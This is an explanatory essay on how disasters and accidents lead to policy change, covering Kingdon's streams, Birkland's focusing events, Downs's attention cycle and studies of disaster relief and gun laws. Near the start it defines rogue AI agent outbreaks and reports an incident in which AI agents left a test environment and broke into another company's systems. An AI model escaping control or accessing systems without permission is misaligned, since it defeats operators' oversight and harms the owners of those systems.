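# When a technology incident changes policy: focusing events, attention cycles and a first outbreak of rogue AI agents

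## How is an incident supposed to change policy?

Some accidents and disasters lead to new laws within months, while others that do more harm lead to little or nothing. In 1933 an earthquake brought down school buildings in Long Beach, California, and the state passed a law on safer schools later that year. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska, and a year later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act after more than a decade of deadlock. By contrast, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) observe in *During Disaster* that school shootings in the United States draw a great deal of official attention but do not often lead to policy change.

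Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how incidents change policy, and the same question now comes up about AI. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task on a computer by itself, choosing each step as it goes. A rogue AI agent outbreak happens when such agents act outside their operators' control and keep running or spreading on computers they have no permission to use. An agent that copied itself onto a stranger's server and kept working there after its owner shut down the original would count. In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an incident short of catastrophe that shows people a larger danger. Whether lawmakers would act on such a warning is a separate question, but it is no longer purely theoretical, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

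### Problems, proposals and politics

The most widely used account of how policy changes comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist. He interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and published the results in 1984 as *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He studied the agenda, meaning the problems officials pay serious attention to at a given time.

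Kingdon treated problems, proposals and politics as three separate "streams", each moving at its own pace, and asked when they come together. He rejected the idea that a politician notices a problem, civil servants draw up the options and the politician then picks the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to work out a solution from scratch. Somebody therefore needs to have a solution ready before the problem gets attention.

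Officials hear of far more problems than they can deal with. Some problems reach them through indicators, such as unemployment or crime rates, and some through feedback on existing programmes. Others reach them through a focusing event, which is a sudden, uncommon, harmful event that draws attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. A problem's severity does not determine whether it gets attention. People compete to describe it, to blame someone for it and to make others feel strongly about it. Kingdon thought that even a major disaster would not hold attention for long unless it confirmed a worry people already had at the back of their minds.

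Proposals develop much more slowly. They take shape inside a policy community, made up of the officials, experts, companies and groups that regularly deal with one policy area. Members try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, and others criticize and rework them. Kingdon called this process "softening". To survive it, a proposal has to look technically workable, fit the specialists' values and have some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. Its cost also has to be tolerable, which often means scaling back the original idea. Many proposals began as answers to a different problem.

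Politics here means whether the people in power want to act. That depends on the national mood as politicians read it, pressure from parties and interest groups, and who holds office. Sometimes politicians already in office change their minds, but often policy doesn't change until an election brings in a new government or shifts the balance in Congress.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that major change is possible. In Kingdon's account, a policy entrepreneur still has to join the three. This is a person or group that promotes a proposal and waits, sometimes for a long time, to attach it to a problem. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define entrepreneurs by the considerable time, energy and resources they put in, but most windows close before anyone has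 used them.

With the USA Patriot Act, the solution came before the problem, and the inquiry into what had gone wrong came last. Thomas Birkland, the political scientist who has done most to make focusing events measurable, points out in the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that many if not most of the act's provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed the act within weeks of the attacks, but the commission to investigate them did not exist for more than a year.

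Cairney and Zahariadis point out that, on Kingdon's account, attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. If so, having a proposal ready helps to keep attention on the problem.

The theory's weakness is that it fits almost anything. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review that counted 311 studies applying it, published between 2000 and 2014 and covering at least 65 countries, although Kingdon had written only about the American federal government. The review found that researchers used the same terms but did not always define them the same way. The theory is good at explaining a law once it has passed, but much less good at predicting which incident will produce one.

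### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" for three rather different things: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, narrowed the term to events that happen at a particular time and place. His definition has five criteria:

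1. The event is sudden.
2. It is relatively rare.
3. People can reasonably call it harmful, or see in it the possibility of future harm.
4. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one geographical area or one community of interest.
5. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The event must be sudden, which excludes crises that build up over weeks or months. DeLeo and colleagues therefore conclude that COVID-19 did not fit the definition. Suddenness also means that nobody could plan around the event, as a campaign group plans around its own rally. Because the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time, companies and agencies that would rather keep a problem quiet get no extra time to prepare an explanation.

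An event that has hurt nobody, such as an AI incident with no casualties, can still meet the criterion of harm if it suggests that something worse could happen. But Birkland's own cases give some reason to doubt that people respond to possible harm as they do to actual harm.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know on the day how much attention an event will draw. He looked for the effects over the following two years and concedes that the theory is "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it works backwards from what happened. An observer can therefore use the definition to identify candidates, but not to predict which of them will become focusing events.

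### From the event to a possible law

Journalists cover the event, and do so more heavily if there are vivid pictures and sympathetic victims. Their coverage is mostly negative because they ask what went wrong. Groups that already wanted to change policy present the event as evidence of policy failure and say that their own proposal would have prevented it or made it less harmful. They testify in Congress, look for allies and keep the event in front of the public.

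Opponents of change have an easier task than its advocates, since they only need to delay. After a school shooting, for instance, the National Rifle Association and its allies argue that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy for political gain and that lawmakers should not decide in haste. Delay helps them because public interest in a problem rises suddenly and then fades while the problem remains, a pattern the economist Anthony Downs called the issue-attention cycle. If advocates win over enough politicians before interest fades, a law may follow. Birkland is clear that an event does not guarantee a change in policy, or any other change.

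He has also changed his mind about part of this mechanism. In his early work he assumed that an event would narrow the debate, since everyone could now see what had failed, but by 2019 he thought this assumption was at best incomplete. The September 11 hijackers had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and then got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress legislated on both checkpoints and doors, but the attacks also revived many older ideas about aviation security, including better bomb detection and tighter controls on people who work around aircraft.

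People offered an even wider range of explanations for the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, blaming guns, music, video games, lax parents, inattentive communities and a lack of money for prevention programmes. Congress responded with harsher penalties and more funding for school security and violence prevention. Birkland argues that these were among the few things Congress could realistically do, because the Constitution limits what it can ban in popular entertainment, local governments run the schools, and the gun lobby blocked gun control. On this evidence, an event starts a wide-ranging debate, and the legislature then acts on the small part of it that it can do something about.

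### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

*After Disaster* remains the main attempt to test these ideas across different kinds of event. Birkland asked why some earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents drew more attention than others. He collected figures on each event's size, such as deaths and property damage, and on its scope, meaning how many people it might reasonably affect. He compared these with the change in the size of the agenda afterwards. His lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005), list the other parts of the model: the amount of news coverage, the number of voices that mobilised to discuss the issue, and their attitude to existing policy.

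The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Birkland's explanation is that earthquakes involve more politics. Witnesses before Congress who mentioned a specific earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those who mentioned none talked mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses at the hurricane hearings talked mainly about relief whether or not they mentioned a specific hurricane. Earthquake policy therefore had advocates who would argue for prevention even when there had been no recent earthquake.

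The laws differ as well. Birkland links a long series of measures, most of them Californian, to particular earthquakes:

| Earthquake | Measures that Birkland links to it |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Field Act on school buildings and Riley Act, both 1933 |
| Alaska, 1964 | National Academy of Sciences studies, 1964–70 |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Fault zoning act, 1972; Hospital Safety Act, 1973; Seismic Safety Commission Act, 1975 |
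| Mexico City, 1985 | California Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act and a law on essential buildings, both 1986 |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Bond measure for public buildings and Seismic Hazards Mapping Act, both 1990 |
| Northridge, 1994 | Programmes for hospitals and marine oil terminals, both 1994 |

The only hurricane he could find with a comparable effect on state policy was Andrew, which devastated the south of Dade County, Florida, in 1992. It exposed shoddy construction, poor enforcement of the building code and an insurance industry unprepared for losses on that scale. Florida changed the code and set up a catastrophe fund.

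The earthquake field had an organised policy community, which the hurricane field largely lacked. The Seismological Society of America dates from 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, and structural engineers built their own discipline from the 1930s. By the 1970s the scientists and engineers had influential allies, among them Senator Alan Cranston and Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, and in 1977 they got a national programme. Hurricane specialists were fewer and less visible, and a national wind programme came only in 2004, modelled on the earthquake programme. Birkland calls disaster policy a "policy without publics". The field depends on technical experts to press for better policy, so it matters a great deal whether they are organised.

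The Mexico City entry is perhaps the most telling in the table. The earthquake did no damage in California, yet the state passed laws afterwards. A group of specialists waiting for an occasion to act would explain this better than local harm does.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy community. Birkland lists other differences between the two hazards. People dread earthquakes more because nobody can predict them, while hurricanes come with a warning and a chance to leave. Large earthquakes kept striking California, which gave the state practice, while hurricane damage was more scattered. Earthquake protection relies mostly on engineering, while hurricane protection relies on limits to where people may build, which are generally unpopular. Two fields are too few to separate these causes. The list of laws also includes only earthquakes that were followed by action.

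After oil spills, groups outside government do the mobilising. Following the *Exxon Valdez* spill, members of environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often than before and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil industry representatives appeared less often, and they talked about oil spills in general and tried to avoid discussing the *Exxon Valdez*. They had good reason to, since television was showing oiled birds and sea mammals in a place that Americans thought of as untouched wilderness. According to the publisher's summary of *After Disaster*, outrage over this visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress.

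By contrast, the nuclear industry was keen to testify after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Part of the fuel in one reactor melted, but there was no visible damage and by all accounts nobody died. Because the damage was so hard to see, industry representatives could argue, and did, that the backup systems had worked as intended and the accident was really a success. Opinion in the field had also hardened by then. Birkland gives both reasons for the difference from the oil spill, so the contrast is only suggestive evidence that visible harm matters.

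Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that the decisive change behind the collapse of American nuclear construction came before the Three Mile Island accident, which many people believe caused it. Nuclear power became one of the cases for their theory of punctuated equilibrium, which explains why policy in a field can stay the same for decades and then shift abruptly. As *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) explains, senior politicians can look at only a few issues at a time and leave the rest to small circles of officials and interest groups. Such a circle has a policy monopoly when its members agree on how to describe the issue and can keep other people out, often by making it sound technical or dull. The monopoly breaks down when outsiders persuade others to see the issue differently, or take it to another venue, such as a court or a different congressional committee. Each new participant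 brings more attention, which brings more participants, and policy can then change a lot quite quickly. By the mid-1970s, nuclear power had come to be seen as dangerous rather than cheap and safe. Several congressional committees and a new regulator had replaced the closed group that used to run the field, and Baumgartner and Jones judged that the civilian nuclear option was dead for practical purposes by 1974, five years before the accident. A law or a collapse that follows an incident may therefore have been on its way already.

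### Agenda change and policy change

Agenda change means that officials have begun to pay serious attention to a problem, while policy change means that they have altered a law, a rule, a budget or an agency. Even many hearings, open letters and bills are signs only of agenda change. Birkland's 1997 study measured the size of the agenda, so its figures show which events got officials talking. For the link between that attention and legislation, he relies on his histories of the separate fields.

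DeLeo and colleagues give one reason why attention may not lead to law. When people disagree strongly about an issue, more attention can lead each side to flood the debate with its own version of the problem, partly to crowd out the others. They also cite research that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open as experience with a problem builds up. Kingdon had noticed something similar with air accidents, where a second crash soon after the first may make what looked like a fluke start to look like a trend. All the mentions of air accidents in his interviews with transport specialists came in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago that year and two aircraft had collided over San Diego the year before.

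Later researchers have tried to build the distinction into Kingdon's theory. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this work, including a model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that replaces Kingdon's single window with two. Entrepreneurs join a problem to a proposal in the agenda window, then have to get the proposal adopted in the decision window, where party numbers and veto powers begin to matter. An incident might open the agenda window without help from anyone in government, but the decision window depends on votes, and public alarm does not automatically lead to them.

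Passing a law doesn't prove that anyone learned from the event, either. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programmes, without asking whether those programmes work. Such laws still count as policy change because they alter budgets, but they change much less than the Oil Pollution Act, which rewrote spill prevention and response.

### Five features to test

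The theories suggest five features of an incident that might decide whether it changes policy. The first is identifiable victims. Birkland expects more coverage when victims are tangible and sympathetic, and psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the tendency to respond more strongly to one named person than to a statistic about many. The second is vivid harm, which is drawn from Birkland's account of news coverage and from the contrast between the *Exxon Valdez* and Three Mile Island. The third is clear blame, based on political scientist Deborah Stone's 1989 work on causal stories, which are accounts of whether someone caused a harm and who should answer for it. The fourth is novelty, because Birkland requires a focusing event to be rare and suspects that events which happen often stop working as focusing events. The fifth is ready-made proposals, which come from Kingdon's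 policy stream. Unlike the other four, they depend on what the policy community did before the incident.

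## How long does public attention last after an incident?

Opponents of a reform can win by waiting if the public loses interest before lawmakers vote. The best-known account of how that happens is Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), written when American concern about pollution had risen sharply within a few years. Opinion had changed much faster than the environment, and Downs concluded that public alarm follows its own cycle, in which interest builds and then gives way to boredom.

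### Downs's five stages

The stages vary in length but, in Downs's view, almost always come in this order:

1. **Pre-problem stage.** Something is badly wrong and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but most people are not paying attention. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public finally notices.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** The public suddenly becomes aware of the problem, often because of dramatic events such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967. People are alarmed but also confident that society can fix the problem fairly soon.
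3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** A solution turns out to need a lot of money and sacrifices from large groups, because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit people. Downs's environmental example is the car, which causes smog and traffic jams but gives millions of people a mobility they want to keep.
4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about the problem, and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
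5. **Post-problem stage.** The issue sits in what Downs calls "a prolonged limbo", with occasional revivals of interest. Agencies and programmes that began at the peak almost always carry on.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, and that those problems tend to have three characteristics. First, a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. Second, the arrangements that cause the problem bring real benefits to a majority or to a powerful few. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or is no longer exciting. When television showed riots every night, for example, people took an interest in their causes, but that interest fell sharply once the footage stopped.

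The first characteristic may explain why the public rarely stops worrying about the economy, which affects nearly everyone directly. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of the article, notes that economic conditions are a constant concern in Gallup's polls, while most other issues come and go. Pollution fits the first characteristic poorly because it reaches almost everyone. According to the conservative blog Power Line, Downs expected pollution's attention cycle to last longer than most.

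### How the cycle has fared

The environment, Downs's own example, soon fell from near the top of the polls. The pollster Harris asked Americans which two or three problems they most wanted the next president or Congress to tackle, and mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970, according to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*. The article attributes the drop to the rise of other issues and to thin news coverage after 1972, apart from the occasional oil spill. Because people could name only two or three problems, mentions of pollution could fall even if people cared about it as much as before.

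By contrast, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows thought the media had kept up the hype for almost a decade after the first Earth Day in 1970. She had watched the environment go through two full cycles of public attention, and she blamed journalists more than the public. In her account, journalists discover something "new", exaggerate it, look for doubters and then drop the subject until they can discover it again.

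Downs had worked from impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for harder evidence in the structure of the US government. It listed 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which a federal organisation was created, replaced or abolished. Such changes usually take a law or something equivalent, so they are closer to policy change than hearings are, although a government can also reorganise its departments without changing any policy. For each policy area, Peters and Hogwood then compared the decade with the most organisational changes to the decade in which the most people named that area in Gallup's polls as the country's most important problem.

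Twelve policy areas appeared in the polls. In seven of them, government organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade. Social welfare was the only area where government activity peaked first. This fits the idea that governments respond to public concern, but wars and economic crises could have driven both. The data are also grouped by decade, so they can't show whether an agency appeared three months after an alarming event or eight years after it.

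Peters and Hogwood also tested Downs's claim that a problem which has been through the cycle keeps more attention than it had before. Across five policy areas, they found 66 per cent more organisational activity after the peak decade than before it. That figure is too high, because their first "decade" covers less than seven years and their last more than twelve. Activity per year was still higher after the peak in defence, international affairs and welfare, but not in transport. Education peaked in the last decade of the data, so there is no later period to compare. The claim therefore holds in three of the five areas, including defence, where the peak was the Second World War.

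Studies of environmental policy support Downs on public interest but not on government. *Political Attention to Environmental Issues* (Breeman, Timmermans and de Vries, 2009) tracks the subject through Dutch newspapers, government plans and legislation. Coverage in the newspaper NRC declined steadily from 1990 until 2006, when Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* revived it. Attention to the environment in Dutch coalition agreements peaked in 1989 and never returned to that level. Lawmaking did not fall as far. Parliament was busy with environmental law in 1992, 1995, 2004 and 2007, and the subject's share of legislation grew while politicians were talking about it less.

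Breeman and colleagues cite similar findings from the United States, where public interest rose and fell but the output of environmental policy became fairly steady. They suggest that Downs overestimated how much politicians follow public opinion and underestimated the role of institutions. In the Dutch case, some of those institutions were European, since part of the later legislation put EU directives into national law. Breeman and Timmermans (2017), in *Dynamics in Attention to Environmental Problems*, later compared government speeches in Denmark, the Netherlands, Britain and Spain. Attention to the environment also rose and fell in these countries, and it declined at national level as the EU took over more of the subject. They add that most policy changes happen among specialists, with little wider attention.

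Other critics say that the model has too many stages and overlooks how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, complained that researchers kept observing waves of media attention but did little to specify or test what produced them.

### What outlasts the attention

Peters and Hogwood pointed out that Downs did not make clear whether the public realises the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If people realise it beforehand, the proposal may fail as they lose enthusiasm. By the time they realise it afterwards, a programme or agency already exists, and it will not disappear just because the public has moved on, since it has a budget, staff who want to keep their jobs, and often clients with a right to be consulted.

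Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the American government set up for the "War on Poverty" in the 1960s. In 1972 it was still running programmes, although poverty had faded as a public issue. Congress replaced the office in the mid-1970s and abolished its successor in 1981, but Head Start, a preschool programme the office had launched, survived in another department. Peters and Hogwood call replacing an organisation in this way "succession" and found that it often follows a burst of new organisations. In commerce, successions made up 38 per cent of changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. One of their explanations is that a government that does a lot quickly makes mistakes and has to correct them later.

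A duty to report can outlast attention in a similar way. If a law requires companies to report every serious fault to a regulator, the reports keep arriving after journalists lose interest. They give officials a regular indicator of the problem. Indicators are one route onto the agenda in Kingdon's theory, and they don't depend on another disaster. Specialists can also use the reports as evidence when interest revives. A modest reporting rule passed at the peak of attention could therefore do more in the long run than an ambitious bill that comes up for a vote a year later.

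*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election returns with government spending on disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. A politician who wants credit while the public is paying attention therefore has good reason to fund relief and leave prevention for later.

### When other news gets in the way

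Downs expected new issues to push out old ones. This is hard to measure, because severe disasters attract both more coverage and more help, so the two would rise together even if coverage had no effect on help. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, the economists Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) avoided this problem by looking at what else was in the news when a disaster struck.

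A storm in India killed 250 people when there was little other news. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid. About a year later, in May 1999, another storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine shooting. The networks covered the Atlanta-area shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the American government.

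Eisensee and Strömberg extended the comparison to 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About a fifth received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. They used the Olympic Games as one measure of rival news. This was close to an experiment, since there is no reason to expect earthquakes abroad to be milder during the Games. Their second measure was the number of minutes each evening's bulletins spent on their top three items. They controlled for country, disaster type, year and month.

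A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news than one on an ordinary day, and 5 to 6 points less likely to receive relief. The normal chance was around 20 per cent, so this was a reduction of a quarter or more. To have the same chance of relief as on an ordinary day, a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths. A disaster in the busiest news period in the data needed nearly six times as many deaths as one in the quietest.

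News coverage mattered most in borderline cases. On average, it probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points, because the outcome for many disasters was certain whether or not they were covered. For disasters that would make the news only on a quiet day, the estimated increase was around 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

A heavy news day might also distract the officials themselves, so television might not be the cause. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the third of each year's cases that had the most competing news. The estimated effect of coverage barely changed, though it became less certain. The Olympic result also held when they left out four Games that had caused political disputes.

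Some kinds of disaster get far less coverage than others, whatever else is happening. A food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on American television news. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of disasters was skewed towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, with less for floods and droughts.

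In the same television data, the chance that a disaster would make the news dropped rapidly for about 20 days and then levelled off. Of the disasters that were covered, 85 per cent made the news on only one day. These were foreign events competing for space in half-hour American bulletins, so coverage of a domestic incident would probably last longer. Eisensee and Strömberg also found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had reported a similar one on another continent in the previous three days, and they did not find that one disaster reduces interest in the next.

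These findings concern a quick and fairly cheap decision. For most of the period, an ambassador's declaration released up to $25,000, and officials could approve more, whereas a law needs many votes over many months. Eisensee and Strömberg think the same pressures apply to domestic policy, though perhaps less strongly, because people have other ways of learning about problems at home. Distraction can also help a bill. According to ScienceNordic, Denmark passed its budget in December 2018, including a controversial centre on the island of Lindholm, with rather muted coverage because a quarrel over a song had dominated the news the day before.

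### Does attention now rise and fall faster?

In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) measured how steeply interest in the most popular items rose and fell in each of seven kinds of data, to see whether the speed had changed over time.

| Data | Period | Clear speed-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter hashtags | 2013–2016 | Yes |
| Phrases in Google Books | About 100 years | Yes |
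| Cinema ticket sales | About 40 years | Yes |
| Google searches | 2010–2018 | Yes |
| Comments on Reddit | 2010–2015 | Yes |
| Citations of physics papers | About 25 years | No |
| Visits to Wikipedia articles | 2012–2017 | No |

On Twitter, a hashtag stayed among the world's 50 most used for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Peak popularity stayed about the same, but topics reached it sooner and faded sooner.

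Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues explain this with an equation that ecologists use for species competing for food. Here the species are topics and the food is attention. If L is the amount of content about a topic, it changes over time as

dL/dt = p · L · (1 − q · Y / K − c · S)

People produce new content by imitating what is already popular, at a rate p. Y is the amount of recent content on the same topic, which people consume at a rate q until they are bored with it, and K sets how much the public can take in. S is the content about all rival topics, and c is how strongly they compete. Without rival topics, the height of the peak depends on p/q. If p and q increase by the same factor, the rise and fall get steeper but the peak stays the same height. Increasing them together in this way was enough to reproduce the changes on Twitter.

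A good fit doesn't prove that faster communication is the cause. A member of the team told the Bernstein Network, a neuroscience organisation, that the data support claims only about collective attention, not about individuals. A hashtag is also much narrower than a policy problem. People can express concern about gun violence through dozens of hashtags in a year, each gone within a day. The study gives reason to expect shorter bursts of interest in a single incident, but it doesn't show that public concern about the underlying problem now fades faster.

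### A bill that needs a year

A hypothetical example shows why the speed of decline matters. Suppose attention stands at 100 in the week of an incident and halves every four weeks. Suppose also that a bill takes a year to become law, and that party leaders will find time for it only while attention is above 10.

| Weeks after the incident | Progress of the bill | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 |
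| 4 | First hearing | 50 |
| 12 | Sponsors introduce the bill | 12.5 |
| 24 | Committee votes | 1.6 |
| 52 | Final vote | 0.01 |

Attention falls below 10 in the fourteenth week, so the policy window closes soon after the sponsors introduce their bill. An incident that drew twice the attention would keep the window open for only four more weeks, and attention would have to start at about 82,000 to stay above 10 for the whole year. Shortening the process would help far more. If the sponsors already had a finished bill that needed only eight weeks to reach a final vote, attention would still be at 25 when the vote took place.

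Real attention does not fall this smoothly, and in Downs's last stage it settles at a low level instead of vanishing. Some bills also pass despite the wait, as the Oil Pollution Act did after the *Exxon Valdez*. A second incident can also help a slow bill pass. If the sponsors kept the bill under consideration and an equally shocking incident happened in week 40, attention would still be at 12.5 at the final vote in week 52.

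## How often do disasters and accidents change policy?

No reliable figure exists for the share of disasters and accidents that lead to new laws. The studies that come closest to providing one cover large numbers of events, including those that led to no change in policy. Famous cases suggest that disasters have a large effect on policy, but these studies mostly find that worse events have little or no measurable effect.

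### Why famous cases mislead

Researchers who list accidents that changed the law usually start from the law and look for the accident behind it. A historian asks why Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, finds the *Exxon Valdez*, and concludes that oil spills can change policy. An equally bad spill that changed nothing is much less likely to be studied. This is a selection problem, because whether a case enters the sample depends on the outcome the researcher wants to explain. Birkland's list of earthquakes and the laws that followed them has this problem, although his comparison of four kinds of event also included some events that drew little attention.

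Studying only the accidents that led to a law can't show whether a feature common among them made a law more likely. Suppose 20 of 200 serious accidents led to a law, and the public knew the victims by name in 16 of those 20. If the public also knew the victims in 144 of the other 180 accidents, the chance of a law was 10 per cent whether or not the victims were known. If the public knew the victims in only 36 of the other 180, the chance was 31 per cent with known victims and 3 per cent without. A researcher would have to examine the accidents that didn't lead to a law to find out which is true.

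A sample that includes events with no policy change afterwards gives a base rate, which is the share of all comparable events that are followed by a policy change. The researcher still has to estimate how many of those changes would have happened anyway. American states passed 3,199 gun laws between 1990 and 2014, an average of two to three per state per year. In a typical state, some gun law would therefore probably pass within a year of a shooting even if the shooting had no effect.

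Selection can also hide accidents that did change policy. If a regulator changes a technical rule after a minor accident, few people outside the industry may notice, and the case will not appear in a history of great reforms.

### Natural disasters and prevention

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, looked for a link between disasters and better policy in 85 countries. Their policy data came from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations programme that began in 2005 and set goals for governments to reduce disaster risk. In four rounds between 2007 and 2015, governments scored their own progress on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning and education, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The researchers measured policy change as the average score in the last two rounds minus the average in the first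 two.

For each country, the researchers counted the disasters between 2007 and 2011 and totalled the deaths, people affected and economic losses. They then divided each figure by the country's long-term average, since a storm season that shocks one country may be normal in another. Their database held 10,976 events going back to 1970, but they used most of these only to calculate the averages.

About three quarters of the countries reported progress. Those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not report more of it than the others, and if anything they reported slightly less. This held for all four measures of disaster, for baselines of 10 to 40 years, and after the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and type of hazard. Individual countries varied a great deal:

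| Country | Disaster measure, compared with its 30-year average | Change in policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Economic losses 3.4 times the average | 0 |
| Chile | Economic losses 5.5 times the average | +0.85 |
| Australia | Deaths 2.9 times the average | 0 |
| Canada | Deaths 0.4 times the average | +0.05 |
| Swaziland (now Eswatini) | People affected 0.6 times the average | +1.55 |

Swaziland improved more than any other country in the data, after a period when disasters affected fewer people than usual. Japan reported no change, although its figures include the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which killed thousands and caused the nuclear accident at Fukushima.

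These scores can show broad progress over several years, but a single law would barely change them. If a new law raised one of the 22 scores by a full point, the country's overall score would rise by only about 0.05. The scores measure progress on goals about natural hazards, so they probably wouldn't reflect Japan's replacement of its nuclear regulator in 2012. The starting scores also cover the same years as the disasters, so a reform passed within months of a 2008 earthquake could raise the starting score and then look like no change.

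The scores are subjective too, and no outside body verified them. A bad disaster might make officials more critical of their own preparations, which would lower the score even if policy had improved. Nohrstedt and colleagues also note that their data cover national policy and don't measure whether people became safer. The study is therefore good evidence that worse disasters do not reliably produce broad reform, but weak evidence about whether a disaster can produce one particular law.

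In 2022 the same research group published a study of 549 cities that counted individual measures, such as flood defences and evacuation routes, rather than using scores. The cities had reported 3,604 measures in 2018 and 2019, which the researchers matched to 673 disasters from the preceding years. Nearly half of the measures addressed a type of disaster that had recently struck the city's region. But after the researchers accounted for other differences between cities, the number of people killed or affected generally made no difference.

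Greater economic damage predicted more measures against the same kind of disaster, but only in countries with stable politics and officials appointed on merit. These are mostly rich countries, which have more expensive property to lose and more capable governments, so wealth may explain both the damage and the response. Cities took more measures after recent disasters than after older ones, which fits the issue-attention cycle. Cities that had been hit more often took fewer measures against other kinds of hazard, which suggests that frequent disasters narrowed their planning.

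Disasters lead to little prevention partly because voters reward only relief spending, as Healy and Malhotra found. Using data on about 3,100 American counties and the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 over its whole life. Yet the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. When a county suffered more damage, its relief spending rose, but its preparedness spending did not rise measurably.

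The $15 figure is an average for the projects the government chose, and the next project on the list might be worth less, but the gap is still large. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters can't see the damage a project prevented, and that the benefit often arrives after the politician who paid for it has left office. Federal emergency officials also told them that criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help the victims. Those disasters did change policy, but they shifted the government towards relief, which wasn't what specialists in prevention wanted. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for every dollar spent on relief in the late 1980s to 5 cents in the early 2000s.

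### More proposals, but the same majorities

American gun laws allow a better test, because each state writes most of its own. When a mass shooting happens in one state, the others give some idea of what would have happened without it. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers all 20,409 gun bills introduced in state legislatures from 1990 to 2014. It defines a mass shooting as one that killed at least four people, at least three of them neither relatives nor partners of the shooter, and that did not involve gang violence or other crime.

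Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state that had a shooting with the change in the other states over the same period. If bills rose from 16 to 20 in the state with the shooting and from 16 to 17 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the shooting would be three extra bills. The estimate is reliable only if shootings happen more or less at random. The researchers checked 32 economic, demographic and policy variables and found that only unemployment predicted where a shooting would happen, so they controlled for it.

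A mass shooting led to about 15 per cent more gun bills in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths in the period. By a rough estimate, it took about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to produce as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. The number of laws enacted rose by 9 per cent across all states, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The results by party are clearer:

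| In the year after a mass shooting | Republican-controlled legislature | Democratic-controlled legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | Up 48% | Up 11%, not statistically significant |
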